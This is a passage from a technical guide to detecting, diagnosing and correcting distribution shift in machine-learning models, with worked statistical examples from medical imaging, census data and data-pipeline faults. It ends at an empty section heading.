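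A permutation test shows whether an MMD² of 0.12 is more than chance would produce. The team pools the examples, randomly splits them into two sets of the original sizes, and recalculates MMD². If 4 of 999 such splits give 0.12 or more, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. When patients have several images each, the team should split by patient instead of by image.

MMD becomes slow for large sets because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples. It also works poorly on raw pixels, since two photographs of the same object can differ in almost every pixel. Teams therefore usually apply it to features from a neural network.

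### Testing the model's own outputs

The model's predictions are often the easiest thing to compare, because the model produces them anyway. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia model trained in August on X-rays from the past year, of which 0.1% show pneumonia. The model flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. Since the model hasn't changed, the increase must come from a change in the X-rays.

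If this is pure label shift, the share of patients flagged depends only on the disease rate π:

share flagged = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Since sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, the share of patients the model flags changes if and only if the disease rate changes, unless the model flags sick and healthy patients equally often. Lipton and colleagues proved this for any number of classes, provided that every class in the target data also occurs in the source data and the model's confusion matrix is invertible. The confusion matrix is the table of how often the model predicts each class for each true class.

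The same equation gives an estimate of the new disease rate. If the model detects 80% of pneumonia cases, its false alarms make up only 0.02% of patients in the source data, and flagging 5% of patients in January implies a disease rate of about 6.2%. But if the hospital had bought a scanner that makes healthy lungs look cloudy, the same jump could consist entirely of false alarms. The test would still correctly detect a change, but the 6.2% estimate would be far too high.

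### How many examples the tests need

Rabanser and colleagues altered the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image data sets, for instance by adding noise to images, rotating them or removing some of those in one class. They then counted how often each test detected the change at the 5% significance level.

| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
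| Model's predicted probabilities, one test per class | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Model's predicted class only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, one test per pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Features from an untrained network, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the predicted probabilities worked best overall, even for changes that were not label shift. The domain classifier did badly on small samples, partly because training it used up half of the examples.

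These averages combine easy and hard cases. With 100 images, the test on predicted probabilities detected 82% of the large changes but only 14% of the small ones, and even with 10,000 it detected only 54% of the small ones. With 100 images, it detected 64% of the changes that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten. Finding no difference with 100 images is therefore weak evidence that the data have not changed.

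Each of these scores should be compared with a baseline from the same source. To get one, the team randomly divides its source patients into two groups and runs the same test on them. If the domain classifier's AUC between these groups is 0.60, the procedure is probably faulty, perhaps because images of one patient are in both the classifier's training and test sets. Comparing two different months at the source hospital gives a second baseline, which is often more useful because it shows how much the data vary when nothing is wrong.

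### Detected differences that may not matter

With enough examples, a test can detect a trivial difference. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their tests easily detected the change of angle, but the classifier was as accurate as before. To check whether a difference matters, they suggest having an expert label the few target examples that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target set, and measuring the model's accuracy on them. This is a severe check because these examples are the least like the training data.

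The best-known experiments on telling data sets apart began with "Name That Dataset", a game that Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced in 2011. They trained a classifier to identify which of several image collections a picture came from, and it did far better than chance. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three much larger collections from the web, YFCC, CC and DataComp, using a million training images from each. A modern network identified the right collection for 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

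As a baseline, Liu and He also drew three sets from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could memorise small training sets perfectly, but it did no better than chance on held-out images. The 84.7% accuracy must therefore come from real differences between the collections.

The differences could still be superficial. Liu and He tried to rule this out by blurring the images, changing their colours, adding noise and shrinking them, and accuracy stayed between 68% and 81%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these changes did not remove one strong clue. The collections' images differ in original size, and resizing them to the same dimensions leaves traces that depend on that size. When the researchers gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks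 assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. The networks assigned about half of the 640-by-640-pixel textures to CC, where that size is common.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then measured how much the collections differ in content. They used features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, to group the images into three clusters, ignoring the names of the collections. Matching each cluster to its best-fitting collection gave 47% accuracy, which they call near chance. Simple classifiers trained on the same features, with the names as labels, reached 67%.

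Clustering finds the largest divisions among images, such as people against landscapes. These need not match the collections, even if the collections contain quite different proportions of each, so the clustering result doesn't show that the collections have nearly the same content. The 67% may reflect resizing as well as content, because the features still carry traces of resizing. A simple classifier on DINOv2 features distinguished original images from artificially sharpened copies 77% of the time.

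Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, provide better evidence about content because they trained a classifier on model-written captions instead of the images themselves. The classifier identified the right collection 64% of the time with short captions and 66% with long ones. With maps showing only the type and location of objects, accuracy was 70%. A one-sentence caption is very unlikely to reveal an image's original size, so the collections clearly differ in content as well as resolution. YFCC has more outdoor scenes, and DataComp has more digital graphics.

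These accuracies don't measure how much the differences matter for a particular task. Liu and He measured this more directly by training a network on each collection and testing it on the others. The network trained on YFCC had a loss of 2.67 on DataComp, much worse than the 1.77 of the network trained on DataComp itself. The network trained on LAION, which comes from the same web crawl as DataComp, had a loss of 1.79. In medical data, detection can be an even less reliable sign of harm, because a hospital's traces are easy to detect but do no harm to a model that ignores them.

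### Harmful differences that input tests miss

A harmful difference between data sets can leave a domain classifier's AUC close to 0.5, the value for random guessing. Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital have a disease and 20% at another, and the hospitals are otherwise identical. A classifier could tell the hospitals apart only by the disease, so its AUC would be at most 0.55, even if it diagnosed every patient correctly. A team might dismiss that as almost no difference, although the disease is twice as common at the second hospital.

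Tests on a model's inputs and outputs can miss concept shift entirely. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a case in which the inputs keep the same distribution but random errors corrupt the target labels. If a model was always right on the source data and 20% of the target labels are wrong, its measured accuracy drops to 80%, but these tests find no difference. The same happens when a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis.

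*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that collecting more unlabelled target data gives a more precise picture of the inputs but cannot reveal how the labels depend on them.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without restrictions on the model, its target accuracy can be worked out from labelled source data and unlabelled target data only if an assumption about the shift is strong enough to determine P(y|x) in the target.

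For example, suppose half of the patients in the source data are ill, and a test flags 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. It therefore flags 60% of all patients and is wrong for 20%. In the target data, it flags only 36% of patients, and the team has no other information about them.

| Assumption | What stays fixed | Error in the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | 75% of flagged patients and 12.5% of the rest are ill | 0.36 × 25% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 17% |
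| Label shift | The test flags 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, so 10% must be ill | 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28% |

The test has become either slightly more accurate or much less accurate, and the unlabelled data fit both possibilities equally well. If the definition of the disease has changed too, the error could take almost any value.

The assumptions behind practical methods are less explicit. The simplest method, average confidence, estimates accuracy by averaging the probabilities a classifier gives to its predicted classes. This works if the model is calibrated on the target, but neural networks are usually overconfident, and calibration on source data often doesn't carry over to the target.

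Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, uses the source labels to choose a confidence cut-off. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 source development images. The cut-off is the confidence that exactly 100 of these images fall below, say 0.62. If 230 of 1,000 target images fall below 0.62, the estimated target error is 23%. The method assumes that the same cut-off is right for both sets.

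A third method trains two models on the same data from different random starting points and uses the share of target images on which they disagree as the estimated error. The estimate is too low when both models make the same mistakes, as they will if they have learned the same shortcut.

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on many data sets. These are the average gaps between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after calibrating the models on source data:

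| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | Thresholded confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New CIFAR-10 set | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Natural changes to ImageNet | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images, WILDS | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Microscope images of cells, WILDS | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Man-made objects, familiar kinds | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Man-made objects, kinds absent from training | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

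Thresholded confidence was the most accurate method in every row, and for several shifts it was accurate enough to be useful. It was off by 18 points when the target contained new kinds of object, which is when a team would most want a warning. The method overestimates accuracy in a simple theoretical case where the feature that really determines the class covers a narrower range in the target than in the source.

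*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when the source and target accuracies of different models fall near a straight line, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree on the source and on the target tend to fall near the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so a team can fit the line from unlabelled data and use it to predict target accuracy from source accuracy. The agreement rates also provide a partial check on the assumption of a linear relationship, because if they don't form a line, the team knows not to trust the prediction. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that the pattern does not hold for every shift. On Camelyon17, for example, source and target accuracy had no clear linear relationship, so the method would be a poor choice there. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024)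 adapts the method to foundation models.

Newer methods reduce the errors but still rely on assumptions. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) calibrates each class separately, because a model trained on few examples of a disease usually has poorly calibrated confidence for that class. It combines several confidence scores and estimates sensitivity and AUC as well as accuracy. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, this reduced the estimation error by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for outlining organs or tumours. The method is mainly for acquisition shift. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) changes the weights of the source examples only as much as needed to make chosen summaries of the source data match those of the target. It relies on an explicit assumption about which parts of the distribution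 stay fixed.

Error estimates based on a model's confidence can also be consistently biased. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that they are too low for radar detectors. It proposes comparing the detector's outputs in use with the frequency of each class in the training labels. This gave better estimates on measured radar data, but the method has not yet been tested on cases where the error rises while the class frequencies stay the same.

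*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows why choosing the right assumption matters. The paper tests a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. One test used customers who had become less active, and another used a simulated software fault that recorded zero activity for half of the customers. Both make customers look less active, but only a real drop in activity makes them more likely to cancel.

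The model's F1 score was estimated in two ways. Importance weighting, which assumes covariate shift, was off by 0.01 when customers' behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when a software fault had changed the recorded data. Optimal transport, which matches current customers to past ones and assumes that only the recording of the data has changed, was off by 0.41 under the behaviour change and by 0.05 under the software fault. When both changes happened together, neither assumption held, and both methods had larger errors (0.11 for importance weighting and 0.36 for optimal transport) than simply assuming that the score had not changed (0.06).

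### A pathology model at two new hospitals

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tests whether the size of an input shift predicts the loss of performance. Guan and Zhou used PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and text, without further training. They took their data from the Camelyon17 patches in WILDS and used hospitals 1 to 3 as the reference. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches, half of them with tumour, from each of hospitals 4 and 5.

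They measured each batch's difference from the reference with MMD, a domain classifier, the Wasserstein distance (the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other) and the Mahalanobis distance (how far examples lie from the reference average, relative to its spread). They divided each score by the average score of 20 batches drawn from the reference itself.

| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
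| --- | --- | --- |
| MMD and Wasserstein distance | About 25 times the baseline | About 25 times the baseline |
| Mahalanobis distance | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Domain classifier's AUC | About twice the baseline | About twice the baseline |
| Change in the model's AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in the model's confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

All four measures detected a large shift at both hospitals, but the model did much worse at only one. The Mahalanobis distance was larger for the other hospital, where the model did slightly better. The multiples are somewhat inflated because the baseline batches came from the same patches as the reference and so resembled it closely.

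The harm from a mismatch also depends on the model. The networks that Koh and colleagues trained on Camelyon17 had the opposite problem and did much worse at hospital 5 than at hospital 4. A measure computed only from the images could not have predicted both results.

Guan and Zhou propose monitoring the model's confidence instead. One of their two indices is twice the average distance of the predicted tumour probability from 0.5, so it runs from 0 (completely uncertain) to 1 (completely certain). This index fell at hospital 4 and rose at hospital 5, as the AUC did. They describe this as a close relationship, but it rests on two hospitals, and an index unrelated to performance would have a one in four chance of moving in the same direction as the AUC at both. The 20 batches from hospital 4 add little evidence, because they total 100,000 patches from a pool of 34,904 and so overlap heavily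 and were likely to give similar results.

### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, the team can run the same tests on successive batches of data, such as one per week. It should compare each batch with data from a fixed reference period in which the model performed well, because comparing each week only with the previous one can miss a slow change that becomes large over a year.

Repeated testing multiplies false alarms. One weekly test at the 5% level produces 2.6 false alarms a year on average, and weekly tests on 20 columns would produce 52. The Bonferroni correction for a year of weekly tests on one column lowers the level to about 0.1% per test. Even then, statistical significance is a poor guide when batches are large, because ordinary differences between winter and summer patients can be significant. It is more practical to run the monitor on a year or two of past data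 and set the alarm threshold above the ordinary variation.

An alarm should prompt the team to investigate, starting with faults in the data. A software fault needs to be repaired, while a real change in the patients may call for retraining the model. Leest and colleagues note that drift in the inputs correlates only weakly with loss of performance. A failed link between two database tables may erase a group of columns with little effect on performance, while a short delay in updating one important column may seriously harm it.

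Regularly labeling a small number of new cases is the most reliable safeguard, because it measures performance directly and can reveal concept shift. Suppose a model's error has doubled from 8% to 16%, and experts label 50 randomly chosen cases a week. After one week, the typical estimate is 16% ± 10 percentage points, which is compatible with the original 8%. After four weeks, it is 16% ± 5 percentage points, which rules out 8%.

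The labelled patients have to include some that the model did not flag. If doctors check only flagged patients, the team can measure the positive predictive value but not how many sick patients the model misses. For a rare disease, a random sample contains few cases: at a disease rate of 1%, 200 patients include only about two. The team can instead label, for example, half of the flagged patients and one in 100 of the others, then count each labelled patient as 2 or 100 patients, respectively, when it calculates performance. Each missed case in the sample then counts as 100, so the estimate of sensitivity will be noisy until many weeks of labels have built up.

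Labels sometimes arrive too late for a weekly check. Leest and colleagues give the example of loans, where it may take months to learn that a borrower has defaulted. Until then, the team has to rely on estimates from unlabelled data, which it should correct once the labels arrive. Prediction-powered inference makes the estimate more precise by combining a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that if the inputs in the two samples are distributed differently, the team must first decide which population the estimate should describe. For monitoring, that should be the patients the model is used on now, even if most of the labels come from earlier patients.

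## Finding which difference causes the loss of accuracy

A new hospital may have a different scanner, older patients and stricter radiologists, and each difference needs a different remedy. If most of the lost accuracy comes from the radiologists' labels, retraining on images from the new scanner will achieve little. Finding which difference matters requires labelled examples from the new hospital, though usually far fewer than training a new model would.

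### Reading the errors

The quickest method is to examine the model's errors. Ng recommends taking about 100 misclassified development examples and noting in a spreadsheet which conditions apply to each. At a minute per example, this takes less than two hours. In Ng's speech recogniser example, someone listens to 100 misrecognised development clips and finds that most were recorded inside cars, with engine and road noise, while most training clips have a quiet background.

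Fixing one condition can remove at most that condition's share of the errors. If a cat detector has a 10% error rate and dogs make up 5% of its mistakes, recognizing every dog correctly would lower the error rate only to 9.5%. If dogs make up half of the mistakes, the error rate could fall to 5%. In a sample of 100 mistakes, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so a sample of that size can identify the big causes but can't rank two with similar shares.

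Counting only mistakes can mislead, because a condition may be just as common among the examples the model gets right. Suppose the recogniser fails on 100 of 500 development clips, and 80 of the failures come from cars. The meaning of that 80 depends on how many of the 500 clips come from cars:

| Clips from cars | Error rate in cars | Error rate elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 of 500 | 80/250 = 32% | 20/250 = 8% |
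| 400 of 500 | 80/400 = 20% | 20/100 = 20% |

If 400 of the clips come from cars, the recogniser does equally badly in cars and elsewhere, and car noise is probably not the problem. The team should therefore tag a random sample of correct examples as well. It may also need error rates for combinations of conditions. Ng's spreadsheet includes a blurry picture of a lion, taken at a zoo on a rainy day. If most of the lion pictures are blurry, the team needs to check sharp pictures of lions and blurry pictures of house cats to find out whether the species or the blur causes the errors.

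Ng also suggests a column for wrong labels. This column matters from the start of a mismatch investigation, because many disputed labels in the target data suggest that its annotators follow different rules. The team should also recheck some correctly classified examples. If it rechecks only the misclassified ones, it will find cases where the model was right and the label wrong but miss those where both were wrong, so the corrected error rate will be too low.

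People who study particular examples tend to tune the model to them. Ng therefore splits a large development set in two. If the set has 5,000 examples and the model gets 20% of them wrong, the team picks a random 500 and reads the mistakes, of which there are about 100. It measures error on the other 4,500 without reading them. If error falls much faster on the 500 than on the 4,500, the team has overfitted to the 500.

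### Separating the mix from changes within groups

Once the team has error rates by group, it can calculate how much of the loss comes from the change in the mix of groups. The model that erred on 5% of young patients and 20% of old ones had an error rate of 8% on the source data. The higher share of old patients in the target data would by itself raise this to 15.5%. Suppose the team now labels some target patients and measures an error rate of 21%.

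| | Source | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error on young patients | 5% | 7% |
| Error on old patients | 20% | 27% |
| Share of old patients | 20% | 70% |
| Overall error | 8% | 21% |

Reweighting the source patients to match the target's mix raises the error from 8% to 15.5%, so the difference in mix accounts for 7.5 points of the loss. The other 21 − 15.5 = 5.5 points come from higher error within the groups.

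The answer depends on the order of the calculation. The overall error would be 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 27% = 11% with the target's error rates but the source's mix of patients. Changes within groups would then account for 3 points and the change in mix for 10. The two calculations assign 2.5 points differently because old patients became both more common and harder to diagnose. Neither order is more correct, so the team should report both results.

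The loss within groups can have many causes. The target's old patients may be 85 rather than 70, its scanner may be worse, or its doctors may define the disease differently. Dividing patients into narrower age bands would test the first explanation, but each band needs enough patients. If the source development set has 400 young patients and 100 old ones, the 15.5% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points, mainly because 70% of its weight is on an error rate measured on only 100 patients. That margin is as large as the apparent loss within groups, even before allowing for uncertainty in the 21%.

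### A decomposition without fixed groups

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) extends this calculation to inputs with many variables. Let R_source(x) be the chance that the model is wrong on input x at the source, and R_target(x) the same chance at the target. We can compare the two only for inputs that occur in both places. If the source has no patients over 80, its data can't show how often the model would be wrong about them there.

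Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both data sets. With p(x) and q(x) for the source and target densities, it is:

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The rise in error then splits into three parts. E is the average over the distribution named beside it. The last column shows the formula applied to the young and old patients, with age group as x.

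| Part of the loss | What makes it large | Possible remedy | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E_shared[R_source] − E_source[R_source] | Hard inputs that the source also contains are more common | Reweight the source data | 3.2 points |
| E_shared[R_target − R_source] | The model is wrong more often on the same inputs | Add input variables or label target data | 4.1 points |
| E_target[R_target] − E_shared[R_target] | The target has hard inputs that are rare or absent in the source | Collect and label such inputs | 5.7 points |

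The method estimates averages over the shared distribution using a domain classifier trained on equal numbers of source and target inputs. It weights each source example by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target example by the probability that it came from the source. These weights never exceed 1, whereas ordinary importance weights can become very large where source examples are rare.

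Bounded weights don't solve the problem of too little overlap. A network could tell the hospitals in Zech and colleagues' X-rays apart almost perfectly, so a comparison of whole images would depend on a few atypical ones. The method also works with a simpler description in place of x, such as age and sex, features from a network, or the label itself. The middle part of the loss then includes the effect of everything the description leaves out. If the description is only age and sex, for example, a bad scanner counts as a change within the same inputs.

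Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that predict employment from US census data. One model, trained on data from West Virginia, was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The researchers had withheld education data, which affects employment and differs between the states. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in the relationship between inputs and labels, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

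In another test, the training data included only people aged 25 or under. Most of the loss on the general population came from inputs missing from the training data, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young people, more of the loss came from hard inputs that the training data contained. Reweighting the existing data then raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues knew which remedy to try because they had created these shifts, whereas an analyst with a real failure has to guess which variable is missing.

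### How often the relationship changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the decomposition to tables of census and traffic data. They examined 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of the pairs, a change in P(y|x) accounted for more than half of the loss. (The paper's introduction puts the share mainly due to such changes at 80%, without explaining the difference.)

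The table shows some of their examples, with the R² of the line relating source and target accuracy across many models.

| Data and shift | Fall in accuracy | Share from P(y&#124;x) | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 points | 65% | 0.50 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
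| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers created the age shift by resampling Californians, because changes in P(y|x) dominated nearly all the natural shifts between places. In these examples, source accuracy predicted target accuracy best when changes in the inputs caused most of the loss of accuracy. Choosing a model by its source accuracy is therefore especially risky when the relationship between inputs and labels has changed.

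A change in P(y|x) may only mean that the inputs omit a relevant variable. When Liu and colleagues added English-speaking ability to the income data, the fall in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and most of the apparent concept shift disappeared. They call the case study a heuristic illustration, and it doesn't prove that language causes the difference in income.

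They also describe a way to find where the relationship has changed. It fits one model to the source and one to the target, weights both towards the shared distribution, and uses a small decision tree to find the inputs where their predictions differ. For California and Puerto Rico, the tree picked out college-educated people in jobs such as management, business and education. A team with a limited budget could start by labelling more target examples from that group.

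These results may not hold for images. Liu and colleagues expect changes in P(y|x) to be rarer in computer vision, because a picture usually contains most of the information needed to label it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) covers 7,650 shifts between places, all in tabular data, so it doesn't test that expectation. Medical images may be an exception, since radiologists can disagree about the same scan.

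### Causal graphs and Shapley values

Separating inputs from labels may be too coarse for a hospital that wants to know whether to recalibrate its scanner or retrain its annotators. A causal graph divides the problem further, using arrows from causes to effects, such as from scanner to image, and from image and annotator to label. The distribution of each variable given its direct causes is called a mechanism. An analyst estimates how the model would perform if some mechanisms came from the target and the rest from the source.

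As with the young and old patients, the result depends on which mechanism changes first. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average over every order. In that example the mix receives (7.5 + 10)/2 = 8.75 points and the changes within groups receive (5.5 + 3)/2 = 4.25. For n mechanisms, the contribution of mechanism i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |I|! (n − |I| − 1)! / n! ] × [ΔM(I with i) − ΔM(I)]

The sum runs over every set I of the other mechanisms, |I| is the number of mechanisms in the set, and ΔM(I) is the loss when only those mechanisms have changed. Averaging keeps the result from depending on the order in which the mechanisms are changed, but it can't correct a wrong graph. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) notes that this kind of attribution assumes the graph is correct. According to *ShapShift* (2026), one related method only needs the features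 to be divided into two sets, which is easier to supply than a graph.

In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues used Shapley values to separate the effects of acquisition and annotation. They trained networks to outline multiple sclerosis lesions, using brain scans of 53 patients from four centres and outlines by seven annotators. In one experiment, they trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on another's. In the other, they trained on scans from three centres and tested on scans from the fourth. They used classifiers to estimate how acquisition and annotation each differed between the training and test data, then reweighted the training data to imitate a change in one at a time.

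| What the experiment changed | Score | Contribution of annotation | Contribution of acquisition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator | Dice | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| Annotator | F1 | 12.8% ± 14.8% | 5.8% ± 12.3% |
| Centre | Dice | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |
| Centre | F1 | 8.4% ± 9.8% | 14.2% ± 12.9% |

The larger average contribution always came from the mechanism that the experiment was designed to change. But the spread exceeds the average in seven of the eight results, so the method would be unreliable for any single pair of annotators or centres. Acquisition also contributed when only the annotator was supposed to change, although it should have contributed nothing. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because the annotators outlined different patients or changed their habits over time.

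The study divides the loss between only two mechanisms. If the fourth centre's patients had different lesions, the method would probably attribute the effect to acquisition. It also needs enough scans to train the classifiers, and 53 patients are few. Gordaliza and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the attributions against cases with known causes, and propose doing so with synthetic data.

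### Changes in people and faults in data

Software faults allow a more direct approach because engineers can often reproduce them. Leest and colleagues developed one in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, the study of the music service whose customers' activity could fall for two reasons. Their method uses records that data systems often already keep, such as whether a link between two tables failed or how old a stored summary is.

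Suppose those records show that the link to customers' profiles now fails for 30% of customers. The team takes older data with known labels and blanks the profiles of 30% of the customers in it, filling the gaps as the live system does. It then reweights the old customers to match the current ones, using only variables that the fault did not affect. The model's score on the altered data estimates its current performance. Comparing that score with the score on the same reweighted data with all profiles intact estimates how much a repair would gain.

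Leest and colleagues tested this method on real data with simulated faults. For the music service with missing values, estimated accuracy was off by an average of 13.5 points when they assumed no change, 4.9 points with ordinary importance weighting, and 3.0 points when they reproduced both the fault and the change in customers. However, assuming no change was slightly more accurate than this method for estimating the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing values.

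A simulated twelve-week run shows that a fault's size is a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, the profile link failed for many customers, but repairing it would have improved performance only slightly. Correcting a mistake in how the system recorded payment types would have improved it most. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance that occurred as cancellations nearly doubled. In the main tests, the method was also given the faults to reproduce, whereas a real team would first have to find them.

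*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes an order for that search. A team first finds whether the change came from the data pipeline, the software that runs the model, or the application that acts on its predictions. It then looks for a fault in that part of the system, and considers outside causes, such as a service outage, only if it finds no fault there. The team may also conclude that the cause can't be determined. The paper includes no experiments to test this proposal.

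### Changing one thing at a time

Controlled swaps, which change one factor and hold the others fixed, give the strongest evidence because they need neither a causal graph nor reweighting. To measure the effect of a scanner, a laboratory scans the same slides on both machines and runs the same model on both sets of images. To measure the effect of annotation, it has two pathologists label the same images independently and scores the model's predictions against each set of labels. The predictions are the same both times, so any difference in score must come from the labels.

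Doing both swaps on the same slides shows whether the effects add up. Suppose a laboratory takes 200 slides from the source hospital and measures these error rates:

| | Source pathologist's labels | Target pathologist's labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source scanner | 8% | 11% |
| Target scanner | 14% | 18% |

The scanner adds 6 or 7 percentage points to the error and the labels add 3 or 4, depending on which changes first. If the model's error on the target hospital's own slides is 21%, the remaining 3 points come from something the experiment did not swap, or from chance. The patients may differ between the hospitals. The staining may differ too, and the experiment did not test it because rescanning a slide leaves its dyes unchanged. To test the staining, each laboratory would have to prepare neighbouring slices of the same tissue.

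Using the same slides also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, with the source labels, the change of scanner turns 16 correct predictions into mistakes and 4 mistakes into correct predictions. Accuracy then falls by 6 ± 4.3 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Two separate sets of 200 slides with the same error rates would give 6 ± 6.1 points.

The result of a swap applies only to the model and equipment tested. In Chai and colleagues' scanner swap, for example, some foundation models were affected much less than others. Swapping annotators measures how much their disagreement affects the score, but it can't show which of them is right.

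### A loss with several possible causes

In many external tests, the test data differ from the training data in many ways at once. In *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators*, Zhaksylyk, Imasheva and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a tumour classifier on patches of breast tissue. They then retrained both without any data from the BRACS collection and tested them on 271 BRACS patches from 22 patients.

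| | AUC, pooled internal test | AUC, BRACS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First version | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.92) | 0.74 (0.66 to 0.82) |
| Second version | 0.86 (0.79 to 0.93) | 0.78 (0.70 to 0.85) |

The researchers list three possible explanations for the loss of accuracy on BRACS, which their study design can't separate. BRACS used a different scanner and staining protocol. Its annotators had graded a range of lesions, which the researchers had to divide into tumour and non-tumour, so some borderline cases may be in the wrong class. The BRACS test set is also small and has a different balance of classes.

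Class balance is the least likely of these to have lowered the AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on the disease rate. The balance also hardly changed, with tumour in 45% of the BRACS patches compared with 50% in the internal test. Sample size is a more serious concern, because the confidence intervals overlap for both versions and a rough calculation from them can't rule out chance for either fall. The two falls aren't independent evidence, since both versions were tested on the same 22 patients.

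It is also unclear how much the staining could have contributed to the loss. Zhaksylyk and colleagues write in their methods that they normalised the stain colours of all tissue, but in their analysis of the loss they write that they applied no stain normalisation. Scanner, staining, annotation and patients all changed together, so reweighting can't separate their effects, just as it can't separate the effects of hospital and disease when one hospital supplies all the cases.

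Measuring the original models' AUC on the 271 patches alone would help identify the cause, and it would need no new data. Those models trained on other BRACS patients, and the patches were already in the pooled internal test, where they made up less than 1% of the total. If the AUC is also about 0.75, the patches are hard to classify or have unreliable labels. If it reaches 0.85, leaving BRACS out of training probably caused the loss.

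One pathologist could next relabel the 271 patches and a sample from the training collections under a single rule. A large improvement in the score would suggest that differences in labeling caused the loss of accuracy. If the score barely changed, rescanning the original slides on another machine would measure the scanner's effect, but the effects of the staining and the patients could not be separated until a laboratory stained new slices of the same tissue.

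## Changing or reweighting the training data

Once a team knows which difference between the training and target data matters, it can make the training data more like the target data or reweight the examples it already has. Its options depend on what target data it can get.

| Remedy | What the team needs | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on target examples | Labelled target examples | There are too few of them |
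| Importance weighting | Unlabelled target inputs | The source lacks some kinds of target input, or P(y&#124;x) has changed |
| Label-shift correction | The model's predictions on unlabelled target inputs | Patients with the same diagnosis look different in the target |
| Synthetic data | Knowledge of how the target differs | The synthetic examples vary too little or differ from real ones |

### Adding labelled target examples

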